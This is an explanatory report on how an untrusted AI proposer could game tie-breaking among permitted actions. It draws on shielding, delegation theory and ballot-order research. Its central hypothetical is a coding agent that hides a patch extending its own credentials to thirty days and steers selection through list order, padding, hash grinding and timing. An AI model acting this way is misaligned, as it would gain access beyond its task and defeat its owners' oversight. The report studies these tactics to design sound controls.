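# Can an untrusted proposer game the tie-breaking rule among permitted actions?

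## Permitted actions, ties and the rules that settle them

A tie-breaking rule selects one option when several satisfy the same requirement and nothing else ranks them. Computer systems apply such rules constantly, mostly without consequence, as when a sorting program puts one of two equal entries first. The rule matters more when the options come from a party with a stake in the result. In many automated systems, one component, often a machine-learning model, suggests actions, a second removes those that break some requirement, and a fixed rule picks one of the rest. An owner who does not trust the first component has reason to ask how much influence the fixed rule leaves it. Few authors have written on that exact question, so most of the evidence comes from related subjects where people compete over ties or order: blockchains, elections, the theory of delegation, network routing and tests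 of AI agents.

### The arrangement, step by step

Suppose a company's website wrongly logs users out on the night the clocks change, and the company asks a software agent (an AI system that writes and edits code) to fix the fault. The agent submits ten patches, or sets of edits to the program's text, and all ten pass the company's forty tests. Nine patches only correct the clock arithmetic. Patch 7 also extends the lifetime of login credentials for automated accounts, including the agent's own, from one hour to thirty days. None of the tests covers these accounts. The company needs only one patch, so it applies a rule written months earlier, such as "take the shortest".

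The agent here is the proposer, the party that suggests actions and that the owner does not trust to share the owner's goals. The forty tests are the permission check, so a patch that passes is a permitted action and any other is forbidden. The chooser is the person or program that applies the final rule, and the sort key is the quantity the rule uses to order the patches, which here is length. The example assumes the worst case, in which the agent prefers patch 7 and is capable enough to act on that preference if the rule gives it an opening.

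Apart from the agent's motive, the story is mostly realistic. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), a survey of AI systems that repair faults in real software, describes the usual last phase as selecting a single patch to show the developer. Test results are often not enough to choose one because, as *R2E-Gym* (2025) points out, a scorer that counts passed tests cannot separate two patches with identical pass rates. Many patches can tie in this way. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark assembled from the work of many different models, contains 27,749 patches that pass the official tests on 619 programming tasks, about 45 per task, even after duplicates and near-duplicates were removed.

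A chooser can apply a further score before it resorts to a tie-break, but ties can remain common. In *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) ran a software agent four times on each task and scored each resulting patch by how many changed lines it shared with the others. Depending on the model and its settings, two or more patches tied for the top score on 16.5 to 47.4 percent of tasks. Some of those ties must be harmless, since identical patches always get identical scores, but the percentages do not separate them from ties between patches that behave differently.

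### When the tie-break cannot matter

*Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) gives the standard account of a harmless tie. It introduced a programming construct that deliberately leaves ties open. A guarded command consists of a condition, called the guard, and instructions that may run only if the guard is true. A programmer writes several of these commands as a set. If no guard is true, the program aborts. Otherwise, the machine runs an arbitrary command whose guard is true, and the order in which the commands are written has no meaning.

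Dijkstra's first example sets m to the larger of two numbers x and y. One branch reads "if x ≥ y, set m to x" and the other "if y ≥ x, set m to y". When both numbers are 4, both guards are true, but the tie doesn't affect the result because either branch sets m to 4. In a later example, the program must find a position of the largest value in a list. For the list 3, 9, 5, 9, the second and fourth positions are both correct, and the program may return either. These results differ, but nothing the programmer asked for favours one over the other.

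Dijkstra made this exact with a rule for proving such programs correct. Let R be the condition that the programmer wants to hold at the end, and let wp(S, R), the "weakest precondition", stand for all the starting states from which program S is certain to finish with R true. For a set of guarded commands, which Dijkstra labels IF, the rule is:

wp(IF, R) = BB and, for every i, Bᵢ ⇒ wp(SLᵢ, R)

BB means that at least one guard is true, Bᵢ is the guard of branch i, and SLᵢ is its list of instructions. The formula means that the program is certain to achieve R only if some branch can run and every branch that can run would achieve R by itself. It doesn't specify how the machine picks among the eligible branches, so the proof holds whether the machine takes the first, tosses a coin or lets an adversary decide.

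If every permitted action satisfies R, then R holds whichever one the chooser takes, under any tie-breaking rule. With the ten patches, the company can therefore be sure of the forty things it tested, even if the agent has complete control over the choice.

The guarantee covers only R. Under another of Dijkstra's laws, if every step of a program is fixed and the program is certain to achieve "P or Q" from a given starting state, then it is either certain to achieve P or certain to achieve Q from that state. This inference fails when ties are left open. The list program is certain to return the second place or the fourth, but neither one is certain. Likewise, the company is certain to get a working login page, but whoever controls the tie-break decides whether the credentials last an hour or thirty days.

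Dijkstra saw that a programmer might want to settle the matter after all, "because, at second thought, he does care", and gave efficiency as a possible reason. A company with second thoughts about credentials can add a forty-first test for the lifetime of automated credentials, which makes the matter part of R and patch 7 a forbidden action. Or it can leave the tests alone and rely on a tie-breaking rule that the agent cannot steer. Adding the test is better where possible, because it restores a guarantee that holds under any tie-breaking rule. But somebody has to think of credentials beforehand, and the next self-serving patch may alter something else. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* that a patch can pass the provided tests without being a correct fix, which is partly why they built their patch selector to ignore test results.

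### When it does matter

The tie-break matters when permitted actions differ in a way that somebody cares about but the check does not measure. Bhagat, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Tie-breaking in self interest cumulative subtraction games*, study a game in which two players take turns removing pebbles from a heap and keep what they remove. Suppose each move takes 3 or 5 pebbles and the heap starts with 14. If both players maximize their own totals, the first player ends with 8 pebbles whether the opening move is 3 or 5, but the second player gets one more pebble if it is 3. After an opening 3, the moves run 3, 3, 5, 3, and the second player collects 6. After an opening 5, they run 5, 5, 3, so the second player collects 5 and one pebble is left that nobody can take.

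The company is like the first player in that its test results are the same either way, with forty passes. In the pebble game, the choice doesn't affect the chooser's own score, so a careless choice hurts only the opponent. The company, however, is indifferent only if it judges by the tests. It would object to thirty-day credentials if it knew about them, and the wrong patch hurts the company itself.

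### A tie-break inside a safety mechanism

Engineers have already built systems in which a rule of this kind limits a proposer's actions. The clearest case comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program, called the agent, tries actions and learns from numerical rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) adds a component called a shield, which holds a simplified model of the agent's surroundings and a formal statement of what must never happen. The shield uses these to compute in advance which actions could make a violation unavoidable, and it blocks them.

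One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The computed shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at up to two litres a second could cause an overflow. When the level falls too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank is back to 4 litres. At most levels between these limits, the valve may be open or closed. The heater's energy use depends on the water level, and the safety rules don't limit energy use, so the energy bill depends on which permitted setting the agent chooses.

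A designer can place the shield before or after the agent. If the shield comes first, it gives the agent a list of safe actions and the agent itself chooses one. If it comes second, it checks the agent's submission and corrects it if necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues recommend that, in this second placement, the agent submit a ranking of actions with its favourite first. The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action, and substitutes a safe action from outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe. For the basic shield, which receives a single action, Alshiekh and colleagues describe the substitute as "arbitrary but fixed".

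This is a first-listed rule applied to a list that the proposer orders, so the agent always gets the permitted action it ranks highest. The designers intended this because they wanted the shield to interfere as little as possible, so that the agent could keep learning. Their experiments support the choice. In a simulated grid where a robot had to avoid a moving obstacle, an agent that submitted rankings of three actions and received no penalty for corrected ones found the optimal path. Agents that submitted one action at a time settled on a worse path.

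Later work keeps the same division of labour. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review by some of the same researchers, suggests that a shield replace a blocked action with a similar one, or with the agent's second choice if a ranking exists. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice of replacement to each implementation. The paper's own implementation picks the permitted action with the highest value according to what the agent has learned.

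All this is sensible if the agent's reward reflects what the owner wants, but an untrusted proposer would receive the same deference. The comparison with the ten patches is limited because the agents in these experiments choose from a short, fixed menu, such as open and closed or four directions of movement, while a software agent writes its own options and can add any number of them.

In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues also warn about repeated choices, using an example with four steps. At each step, action A is harmless and action B carries a 10 percent chance of disaster, and the specification allows a total risk of 10 percent. A shield that considers only future risk permits B at the first step, because the agent could take A from then on. If nothing goes wrong, it permits B at each later step for the same reason. An agent that takes B all four times runs a risk of 1 − 0.9⁴,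 or about 34 percent. The reviewers accept this weakness because shields that keep account of past risks tend to be overcautious and hard to compute. For tie-breaking, the guarantee for every permitted action therefore has to cover the whole sequence of choices. If each action is checked separately, a proposer who wins every tie may gain more in total than it could from any single tie.

### The rules, and what a proposer might control

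Five tie-breaking rules are common enough to deserve separate treatment.

| Rule | Sort key | What determines the sort key |
|---|---|---|
| First listed | Position in the list | Whoever puts the list in order |
| Shortest | Number of lines or characters | The text of the proposal |
| Alphabetically first | The text or its name, compared letter by letter | The text of the proposal |
| Lowest hash | A number computed from the text | The text, through a public calculation |
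| Random draw | A number drawn for each proposal | The source of randomness |

The shield uses the first of these. A selector in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) uses the second. Among patches with the same fix, it prefers those that also change the tests, then those that leave fewer lines. Yang and colleagues use the fourth. When their measures of agreement between patches fail to separate two groups, their program breaks the tie with a hash. Another step of the same program considers compactness first and the hash last.

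A hash is a fixed-length number that a program computes from a text. Any change to the text changes the number unpredictably. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a number that programmers write as 64 characters, using the digits 0 to 9 and then the letters a to f. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Under a lowest-hash rule, "Hello" wins because 1 comes before 2, which nobody could predict without computing the hashes. However, the same text gives the same hash on every machine, so a proposer can find out how a patch will rank before submitting it and try another wording if it would rank badly. This practice is known as grinding.

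A proposer might influence the result through the contents of the list, the sort key, or the time of submission. The agent wrote all ten patches and could have submitted only patch 7, leaving no tie to break. If the rule puts the shortest patch first, the agent can strip the comments out of patch 7 and pad the other nine. Timing matters if, for example, the company publishes a random number each morning, uses it to order whatever patches have arrived by evening, and lets the agent choose which day to submit. The agent can then work out which patch would win and wait for a morning that favours patch 7.

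The rules differ in which of these points they leave open to the agent. If a number drawn after submissions close settles the tie, the agent can't adjust a sort key or gain by waiting, but it still wrote the patches in the draw. With the current ten patches, a fair draw gives patch 7 a one in ten chance of being chosen.

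## Who writes the list of permitted actions

Patch 7 has a one-in-ten chance of being picked only because the agent submitted nine other patches. The agent could have submitted patch 7 alone and avoided the tie. Requiring more patches doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that a thousand different patches would pass the tests, and that five of them extend the life of the agent's credentials. A fair draw from all thousand would pick one of those five 0.5 percent of the time. If the agent submits only those five, an equally fair draw always picks one of them, because the agent has already excluded the other 995.

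The draw starts to limit the agent once the list includes an independent entry, a permitted action that the agent neither wrote nor selected. If one of the company's developers also repairs the clock arithmetic and her patch passes the tests, patch 7 wins a fair draw half the time. Against nine such patches it wins one time in ten, and the agent can no longer improve its odds by leaving something out. In general, if *a* entries serve the agent and *m* are independent, the agent wins a fair draw with probability *a*/(*a* + *m*). The agent can still raise *a* by submitting copies of patch 7, unless the company merges copies or allows each party only one entry.

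Both conditions in the definition matter. An agent that collects five patches from public code archives wrote none of them, but it selected all five, so drawing among them still gives no protection. The developer's patch must also be a permitted action. If only the agent can write a fix that passes, the company cannot get an independent entry. This is most likely on hard tasks, the ones for which the company wanted a capable agent.

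A complete list of permitted actions would also work. In Alshiekh and colleagues' hot-water tank example, the valve has two settings and the shield itself computes which are safe, so the agent cannot keep a safe setting off the list. Nobody can list every patch that passes forty tests, but a program can sometimes sample from such a set without listing it.

### Why a longer list seldom helps

Economists study this as a delegation problem. A "principal", here the owner, leaves a choice to a better-informed "agent", here the proposer, and controls only which choices to allow. The version closest to the ten patches is in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010), where the owner can verify the features of the project the proposer picks but doesn't know which other projects the proposer could have picked. The idea came from merger control, where a competition authority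 sees the merger a firm proposes but not the ones the firm considered and dropped.

In the working-paper version, Armstrong and Vickers (2008) ask whether the owner would gain by demanding a list of projects and choosing from it. If the owner can verify only the winner, the owner gains nothing from a list under any rule that doesn't use chance, because the proposer can pick its favourite among the projects that could win on some list and add whatever else the rule requires for it to win.

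Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) prove a closely related result in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*. For any such procedure, and any strategy that is best for the proposer under it, there is a set R of acceptable solutions such that the outcomes are identical if the owner lets the proposer submit one solution from R. R is easy to find for the rules in this report's table of sort keys that involve no chance. If a list contains only one patch, that patch is the first, the shortest, the alphabetically first and the one with the lowest hash. The proposer can therefore get any permitted action chosen by submitting it alone, so R is the whole set of permitted actions.

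An owner who can verify every listed project has more power. If the owner also knows that the proposer has exactly two projects, it can demand both and take the one it prefers. Armstrong and Vickers consider that situation implausible, and note that the demand fails if the number of projects is uncertain or if the proposer can fabricate extra ones. A firm with one merger in mind could construct a second that is slightly worse for everybody. A software agent can do the same with very little effort. If a company insists on ten patches, the agent can submit patch 7 and nine worse versions of it.

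The owner's only remaining power is to refuse. Guo and Shmaya (2022) observe in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* that an owner who must take something from every non-empty list has no bargaining power, because the proposer can list only its favourite project and get it. They measure the owner's loss as "regret", the value to the owner of the best available project minus the expected value of the outcome.

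In one of Guo and Shmaya's examples, the owner combines refusal with chance. Project A is worth 1 to the proposer and 1/2 to the owner. Project B is worth nothing to the proposer and 1 to the owner, who doesn't know whether B is available. If the owner always accepts A, the proposer hides B and the regret is 1/2. If the owner always refuses A, the regret is 1/2 whenever A is the only project. The owner can do better by tossing a coin. When the proposer lists only A, the owner accepts it half the time and otherwise takes nothing. When the proposer lists both, the owner picks each half the time. The proposer expects 1/2 either way, so it loses nothing by listing B, and the owner's regret falls to 1/4 in both cases. Guo and Shmaya prove that no procedure can guarantee regret below 1/4 when either side's payoff can be anything from 0 to 1, and that the owner can achieve 1/4 with lists of at most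 two projects.

A lottery can therefore discourage a proposer from hiding options, but only if the owner is willing to sometimes accept none of them. The company would have to refuse half of all patches that are listed alone, leaving its login page broken. It would also have to know what each listed patch is worth to both sides, and if it knew that about patch 7, it would forbid the patch outright.

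### The default as a rival entry

Refusal leaves the status quo in place, so the status quo works like an extra entry on the list that the proposer didn't choose. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much can depend on the status quo. In their model, an official called the agenda setter proposes a budget, and if voters reject it, a known fallback budget applies.

Suppose the middle voter decides the vote, wants a budget of 40, and dislikes deviations in either direction equally. The setter wants as large a budget as possible. If the fallback is 10, the voter will accept anything up to 70, so the setter proposes that. If the fallback is 30, the setter can get only 50. The setter gains power when the fallback is worse for the voter. Similarly, a company whose users are locked out will accept a worse patch than a company with a cosmetic fault.

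The proposal of 70 leaves the voter indifferent, but how the tie is broken hardly matters, because if indifferent voters vote no, the setter proposes 69.99 instead.

In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) let the setter make a series of proposals, adapting each one to the results of earlier votes. Even though the voters look ahead and the setter can't commit to future proposals, she gets her favourite outcome given enough rounds, whatever the original default. The result depends on a condition called manipulability, which means that for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. Ali and colleagues prove in the online appendix that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for the setter to get as close as she likes to her favourite.

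Dividing money shows why the condition often holds. Suppose three voters have 30 each out of 100, and the setter has 10.

| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter | Who gains besides the setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | |
| First | 31 | 31 | 0 | 38 | Voters 1 and 2 |
| Second | 0 | 32 | 1 | 67 | Voters 2 and 3 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 2 | 97 | Voters 1 and 3 |

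Each step benefits a majority, yet all three voters finish far below 30.

The setter succeeds here because the majority changes from one vote to the next. The company's forty tests don't change this way, so a long series of patches can't weaken them. The setter's situation is more like that of a company where a panel of reviewers compares each new patch with the current program and decides by majority vote.

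### Making the check stricter

If the permission check is strict enough that every permitted action is acceptable, the proposer may list whichever permitted actions it likes. Dijkstra's rule for guarded commands expresses the same guarantee. The check alone must then exclude every unacceptable action, and delegation theory gives some idea of how demanding that is.

Armstrong and Vickers describe a project by its value *u* to the proposer and its value *v* to the owner. In the simplest case of their model, used here, the owner cares only about *v*. They prove that if the proposer sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the owner should permit a project only if *v* is at least some threshold *r*(*u*), which rises with *u*. A project that the proposer likes more must therefore also offer the owner more. Permitting every project with *v* above zero would be too lenient, because refusing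 a project worth barely more than zero loses the owner almost nothing and may lead the proposer to choose another permitted project that is worth much more to the owner.

They solve one case exactly. Let *u* be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and *v* anywhere between −1 and 1. Let the number of available projects vary at random around an average of μ, following a Poisson distribution. The best threshold is then:

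r(u) = μu / (4 + μu)

For the project that the proposer would like most (*u* = 1), the owner should require a *v* of at least 1/3 when μ is 2 and about 0.93 when μ is 50. As μ grows without limit, the threshold approaches the highest possible *v* and the proposer loses almost all discretion. A software agent that can produce patches with little effort resembles a proposer with a very large μ, so the check has to grade its work more finely as the agent becomes more capable.

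Kleinberg and Kleinberg ask how much an owner loses by relying on such a check. In their main model, the proposer draws *n* solutions independently from a known distribution and submits one. Each solution is worth *x* to the owner and *y* to the proposer. The owner sees only the submitted solution and accepts it if *x* clears a threshold. With a suitable threshold, the owner's expected value is at least half of what it would get by seeing all *n* solutions and choosing the best, however much the proposer's preferences conflict with the owner's.

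The guarantee comes from a problem about gambling. A gambler sees *n* prizes one at a time and must either take each prize or give it up for good. A prophet knows all the prizes in advance and takes the largest. By a type of theorem called a prophet inequality, the gambler can expect at least half as much as the prophet by taking the first prize above a well-chosen threshold. Kleinberg and Kleinberg connect the two problems by ordering the solutions from the proposer's most to least favourite. The proposer submits the first solution that clears the threshold, which is the one the gambler would take.

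The proof is short if *x* varies continuously. Let x\* be the value of the best of the *n* solutions, and choose a threshold T that x\* exceeds with probability 1/2. Half the time, then, the owner gets at least T. The owner also gets whatever the accepted solution is worth beyond T. For any given solution, the chance that no other solution exceeds T is at least 1/2, and in that event the proposer has nothing else to submit. The owner therefore collects, on average, at least half of each solution's excess over T, which gives:

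expected value to the owner ≥ ½T + ½E[max(x\* − T, 0)] ≥ ½E[x\*]

The proposer's preferences don't appear anywhere in the calculation.

Suppose the agent draws ten patches, each with quality uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of the ten averages 0.91. Without a threshold, an agent whose preferences are the exact opposite of the company's would submit the worst, which averages 0.09. With a threshold of 0.933, no patch qualifies half the time and the company gets nothing. Otherwise it gets at least 0.933, so it averages at least 0.47. If the two sides' values are independent and vary continuously, a different threshold guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best. If the owner can also observe *y*, it can raise the guarantee towards 74.5 percent for large *n* by demanding more from solutions that the proposer likes.

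These guarantees depend on conditions that a company with a software agent may not meet. The owner must know the distribution and the number of draws, and must be able to commit to rejecting substandard work. The proposer must also find its solutions by chance, whereas an agent that writes patches can design them. Most importantly, *x* must include everything the owner cares about. All ten of the original patches score forty out of forty, so any threshold on the score either permits patch 7 or forbids all ten. A stricter check can make control of the list harmless only if it measures the differences that the company had left to the tie-break.

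### When the proposer may be a friend

The company might still want the agent's judgement on matters that the tests don't measure, since the agent may share the company's aims. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies this gamble with a medical example. A designer must decide which patients receive a risky treatment, which is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms. No treatment is worth 0. The designer knows what fraction of each group of patients would benefit but not which individuals, so the patients in a group are tied. An AI with more data on each patient can break the tie, but it may be trying to either maximize or minimize the designer's payoff.

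The designer can set a treatment rate, which fixes the fraction of each group that receives treatment but lets the AI choose who receives it. The designer can also restrict the AI's inputs, which limits how well its data can separate patients who would benefit from those who wouldn't. Each combination of treatment rate and input restriction has a best-case payoff, with a helpful AI and favourable data, and a worst-case payoff, with a hostile AI and unfavourable data. The risk-reward frontier is the set of combinations from which the designer can't improve one payoff without reducing the other.

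In their worked example, 4/9 of the group would benefit.

| Design | Share treated | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI and treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrestricted inputs | 4/9 | 4/9 | −4/9 |
| Restricted inputs | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/18 |

With unrestricted inputs, a helpful AI treats exactly the patients who benefit, and a hostile one treats only patients whom the treatment harms. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the frontier then has a slope of −1 for any mix of groups, so each unit gained in the best case lowers the worst case by one unit. A designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should therefore ignore the AI.

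The restricted design allows only data under which at least a third of the patients in any subgroup the AI can distinguish would benefit from treatment. Even a hostile AI must treat at least one patient who benefits for every two it harms, so the possible gain is three times the possible loss. For a designer who puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, this design is worth 1/36, compared with −1/9 for the unrestricted one. With several groups, such a designer should rely on the AI first where the fraction who benefit is closest to one half, because the designer's own information is least useful there.

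A limit on the number of patches is like the treatment rate, since it controls how many entries the agent submits but not which ones. Keeping the agent from seeing the code that manages credentials is like an input restriction, because it makes a patch like number 7 harder to design. But Fudenberg and Liang's AI has much less control over its list than a software agent does, since the AI can't invent patients or leave any out of the group.

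### Several proposers

Asking more than one party for proposals is the most direct way to get independent entries, and it can also make the proposers compete. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) analyses a procedure in which each proposer submits at most one solution. The owner takes the solution it values most, using a tie-breaking rule if several are equally good, and a proposer gains only if its own solution is chosen.

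If every proposer knows what solutions the others have, the owner is sure to get at least the value of the second-best proposer's best solution. Suppose the strongest proposer's best solution is worth 0.9 to the owner and its nearest rival's best is worth 0.7. The strongest proposer can't win with anything worth less than 0.7, because the rival would propose its 0.7 solution and win instead. Unlike Kleinberg and Kleinberg's threshold, this guarantee doesn't require the owner to know anything about the distribution of solutions.

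The proof relies on a tie-breaking rule that doesn't use chance, such as a fixed ranking of the proposers. Its main step shows that only one proposer can win once all of them have settled on their best strategies. If two could win, each would have a worst solution that it sometimes submits. Whichever of these the owner values less, or whichever loses the tie-break if the owner values them equally, would always lose to the other proposer. The proposer submitting it would do better to leave it out, which contradicts the assumption that both strategies were already best. Every proposer except the winner therefore gets nothing, even though each is free to submit its best solution. This is possible only if the winning solution is at least as good as all of those.

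Hajiaghayi and colleagues warn that breaking ties at random can weaken competition between proposers. For example, two proposers might each have one solution worth 0.5 to the owner and 10 to themselves, and another worth 0.6 to the owner and 4 to themselves. If a coin flip settles ties, both can submit the first solution and expect 5 each. Neither gains by switching to the second, since a certain win would bring only 4. Under a fixed ranking, the lower-ranked proposer would get nothing from the tie, so it would switch to the second solution. The other must then match it to win, and the owner gets 0.6.

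This is a real argument against random draws, but it applies only where a proposer can escape a tie by offering the owner something better. No patch can score more than forty out of forty, so competition over test results doesn't reduce how long the credentials last. A second proposer helps the company only by supplying an entry that the first one doesn't control.

Competition also fails when one proposer is so strong that its worst solution beats everyone else's best. It can then submit any solution it likes, as if it had no competitors, and an owner who doesn't know the distribution may lose almost all of the possible value. Proposers of similar strength can also serve the owner poorly if they don't know what solutions the others hold. When their interests directly oppose the owner's, each may submit the solution that is worst for the owner, accepting a smaller chance of winning in return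 for a larger gain if it wins.

The model also assumes that a proposer gets nothing when a rival wins, which may not be true of two copies of the same AI. If both are trying to get long-lived credentials, each succeeds when the other's patch wins, so a company that asks ten copies for one patch each may receive ten versions of patch 7. A human developer or an unrelated AI is more likely to provide an independent entry, as long as they can write a patch that passes the tests and have no interest of their own in the credentials.

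## First-listed rules and the evidence from ballots

An independent entry protects the company only if it could be chosen. Under a first-listed rule, an agent that compiles the list can prevent this by putting patch 7 above the developer's patch, just as the agent in the shield experiments got the safe action it ranked highest. Favouring another fixed position, such as the last permitted patch, doesn't help because the agent can put patch 7 there instead.

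Control of the order also lets the agent exploit mistakes in the permission check. Suppose the agent writes ten harmful patches, and the tests independently miss the harm in each one with probability 1/10. It lists these first, followed by a harmless patch that is certain to pass. The chance that at least one harmful patch passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and the chooser then selects a harmful patch because it comes before the harmless one. If the chooser instead drew at random from the permitted patches, the chance of a harmful result would fall to about 38 percent. The agent risks nothing by trying, because the harmless patch is still chosen if the other ten fail. The company could change that by rejecting the whole list whenever any entry on it fails.

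The company can also take the ordering away from the agent, but then it needs another way to rank patches. If patches rank by time of arrival, an agent that answers in two minutes will beat a developer who needs an afternoon. If the agent can also revise its entry without losing its place, it can submit something trivial at once and swap in patch 7 later. Always putting the developer first is safer, but then the company uses the agent's work only when the developer's patch fails.

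### Voters who take the first name

In all these cases the chooser has to follow the order. Voters are free to ignore it, so elections are useful evidence of how much order matters when it isn't binding.

Two psychological explanations predict an advantage for the first name. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, argue that people considering a list usually look for reasons to choose each option and think less about each one as they tire, so they think of more reasons to favour early candidates. By the same reasoning, if voters can think only of reasons against the candidates, they may think of the most objections to the first, and the last may benefit. The second explanation is that a voter who knows nothing about any candidate, but feels a duty to vote, may settle for the first acceptable name.

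This is hard to test because many ballots list names alphabetically, so an apparent advantage for the first position may be an advantage for certain surnames. Ohio avoids the problem by rotating names between precincts, the small areas in which it counts votes. Officials use alphabetical order in the first precinct on their list, then move the top name to the bottom for each following precinct, restarting the cycle once every candidate has been listed first. Miller and Krosnick used the 1992 returns from the state's three largest counties to compare each candidate's share of the vote in different positions.

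This isn't quite a random experiment, so the researchers checked whether precincts with different name orders were otherwise alike. Of 159 comparisons of turnout and voter numbers, two showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone could have produced about eight. Census data for one county was similarly reassuring.

Name order had a significant effect in 57 of the 118 races tested, and nearly all of these effects favoured the first position. Where the effect was significant, a candidate gained between 2.3 and 2.5 percentage points on average from being listed first rather than last.

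A simple model helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose a fraction *d* of voters take whichever name comes first, and everyone else votes the same way whatever the order. If a candidate in a two-way race has the support of a fraction *s* of those other voters, her total share is:

(1 − d)s in second place, and d + (1 − d)s in first place

The difference is exactly *d*, so a gap of 2.5 points corresponds to about one voter in forty taking the first name, net of any who take the last. For a chooser bound by a first-listed rule, *d* is 1.

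Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, found larger effects in party primaries, where a party's supporters choose its candidates. New York City also rotates names by precinct, and they examined all 79 contested races in its 1998 Democratic primary. For each race, they compared the total vote for whoever was listed first with an even split. In the four-way race for governor, the first position received 27.3 percent of the vote, when it should have received 25 percent if order had no effect. The first position did better than an even split in 71 of the 79 races.

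These figures measure something different from Ohio's, although they look similar. With *n* candidates, the first position's gain over an even split is *d*(1 − 1/*n*), because some of the voters who follow the order would have chosen that candidate anyway. The 2.3-point gain in the governor's race therefore implies that about 3 percent of voters followed the order. For minor party offices, where most races had two candidates, the average gain was almost 4 points, which implies a *d* of nearly 8 percent. Results for individual small races are much less certain, and in a few of them the first position did worse than the second.

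Even a small advantage from being listed first can decide a close race. In one of the New York contests, for a seat in Congress, Anthony Weiner beat Melinda Katz by fewer than 500 votes out of 45,113. Katz led 3,575 to 3,282 on the ballots that listed her first, and Weiner led 3,729 to 3,110 on those that listed him first. Koppell and Steen conclude that Katz would probably have won if she had been listed first on every ballot. In seven of the 79 races, the advantage of being listed first exceeded the winner's margin.

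Miller and Krosnick thought that name order had probably done little to undermine American democracy, although they calculated that four of their 118 races would have had a different winner under one of the possible fixed orders. Koppell and Steen reject that conclusion because general elections in Ohio are weak evidence about primaries. Their research began as support for a lawsuit that G. Oliver Koppell, the father of one of them and a candidate in the 1998 primary, brought against New York State's ballot rules. That is a reason for caution about how strongly they argue for reform, but their estimates come from official vote counts, and both studies find the same general pattern.

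### Why the estimates differ

Most of the variation in the effect of ballot order depends on how much other information voters have. Miller and Krosnick estimated that party labels on Ohio ballots reduced the effect by 1.34 points, after allowing for news coverage and other features of the race. The races with the most news coverage had effects 1.56 points smaller than those with the least.

The effect of ballot order differed between two Ohio races held on the same day. In the presidential race, being listed first instead of last changed George H. W. Bush's and Bill Clinton's vote shares by less than half a point each in all three counties. In Franklin County's race for chief justice of the state supreme court, the two leading candidates each gained more than 6 points from being listed first.

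Primaries resemble the second kind of race because voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates from the same party. The gain from being listed first in a primary also depends on how prominent the race is. In New York it was roughly 2 points for statewide offices and nearly twice that for party posts. A Texas study summarised in Democracy Docket's *How Ballot Design Impacts Election Results* found a gain of one or two points in primaries that were prominent or where voters knew the names, and up to 10 points in others. For elections to Australia's House of Representatives, where party loyalties guide most voters, Meredith and Salant (2013) cite an estimate of about one point.

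The evidence on voters' own knowledge is less direct. In the five races that appeared on the ballot in all three Ohio counties, name order made an average difference of 3.65 points in Franklin County, 1.66 in Hamilton and 1.08 in Cuyahoga. In an exit poll, voters in the region around Franklin County were the least likely to have attended college, which fits the theory. But three counties are too few to confirm it, and Franklin also used different voting machines from the other two. Miller and Krosnick also expected tired voters to rely more on name order towards the end of a long ballot, but they found smaller effects there after allowing for publicity and party labels.

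One much larger estimate is hard to reconcile with the rest. According to MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*, a later study by Krosnick, Miller and Michael Tichy found that George W. Bush's share of the 2000 presidential vote in California was almost 10 points higher when he was listed first than when he was listed last, but put the effect at just under two points with the ballots used in other states. It is hard to see why so many people would rely on ballot order to choose a president. Ohio State News reported in *New research shows candidate name order will matter in California recall election* that the other presidential candidates' gains were not statistically significant. The California figure is therefore a poor guide to the usual effect of being listed first.

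Some voters who have no reason to prefer any candidate break the tie by choosing the first name listed. Party labels and news coverage leave fewer voters in that position. A company choosing between patches with equal test results is like these uninformed voters, not like the electorate as a whole.

The small percentages from elections therefore can't be used to estimate the agent's influence. They are averages over millions of voters, most of whom have a preference and each of whom controls one vote. A first-listed rule makes a single choice and always selects the top entry, regardless of what the entries contain. The ballot figures would be more relevant if the company let a person or a language model read all the patches and pick one freely, since that choice might depend partly on other reasons and still lean towards the first patch.

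### Getting to the top of the ballot

Because being listed first wins votes, politicians have a reason to control the rule that decides who is listed first. New York adopted a law in 1970 that put incumbents first, and the state's highest court struck it down the same year. Koppell and Steen explain that the legislature replaced it with rotation, but only in New York City, because the invalid law had applied only there. Florida law put the governor's party first on every ballot, Ohio State News reported after the 2000 election. The governor at the time was Jeb Bush, whose brother George won the presidency by winning the state. Krosnick said that first place had almost certainly made the difference. The official margin was only 537 votes out of nearly six million, so his argument holds even if the true effect was far smaller than the estimate from California.

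In both states, the advantage went to people who already held power. Australia's experience shows how a party can exploit even alphabetical order, which looks more neutral because no official decides who goes first and few people would change their surname for an election.

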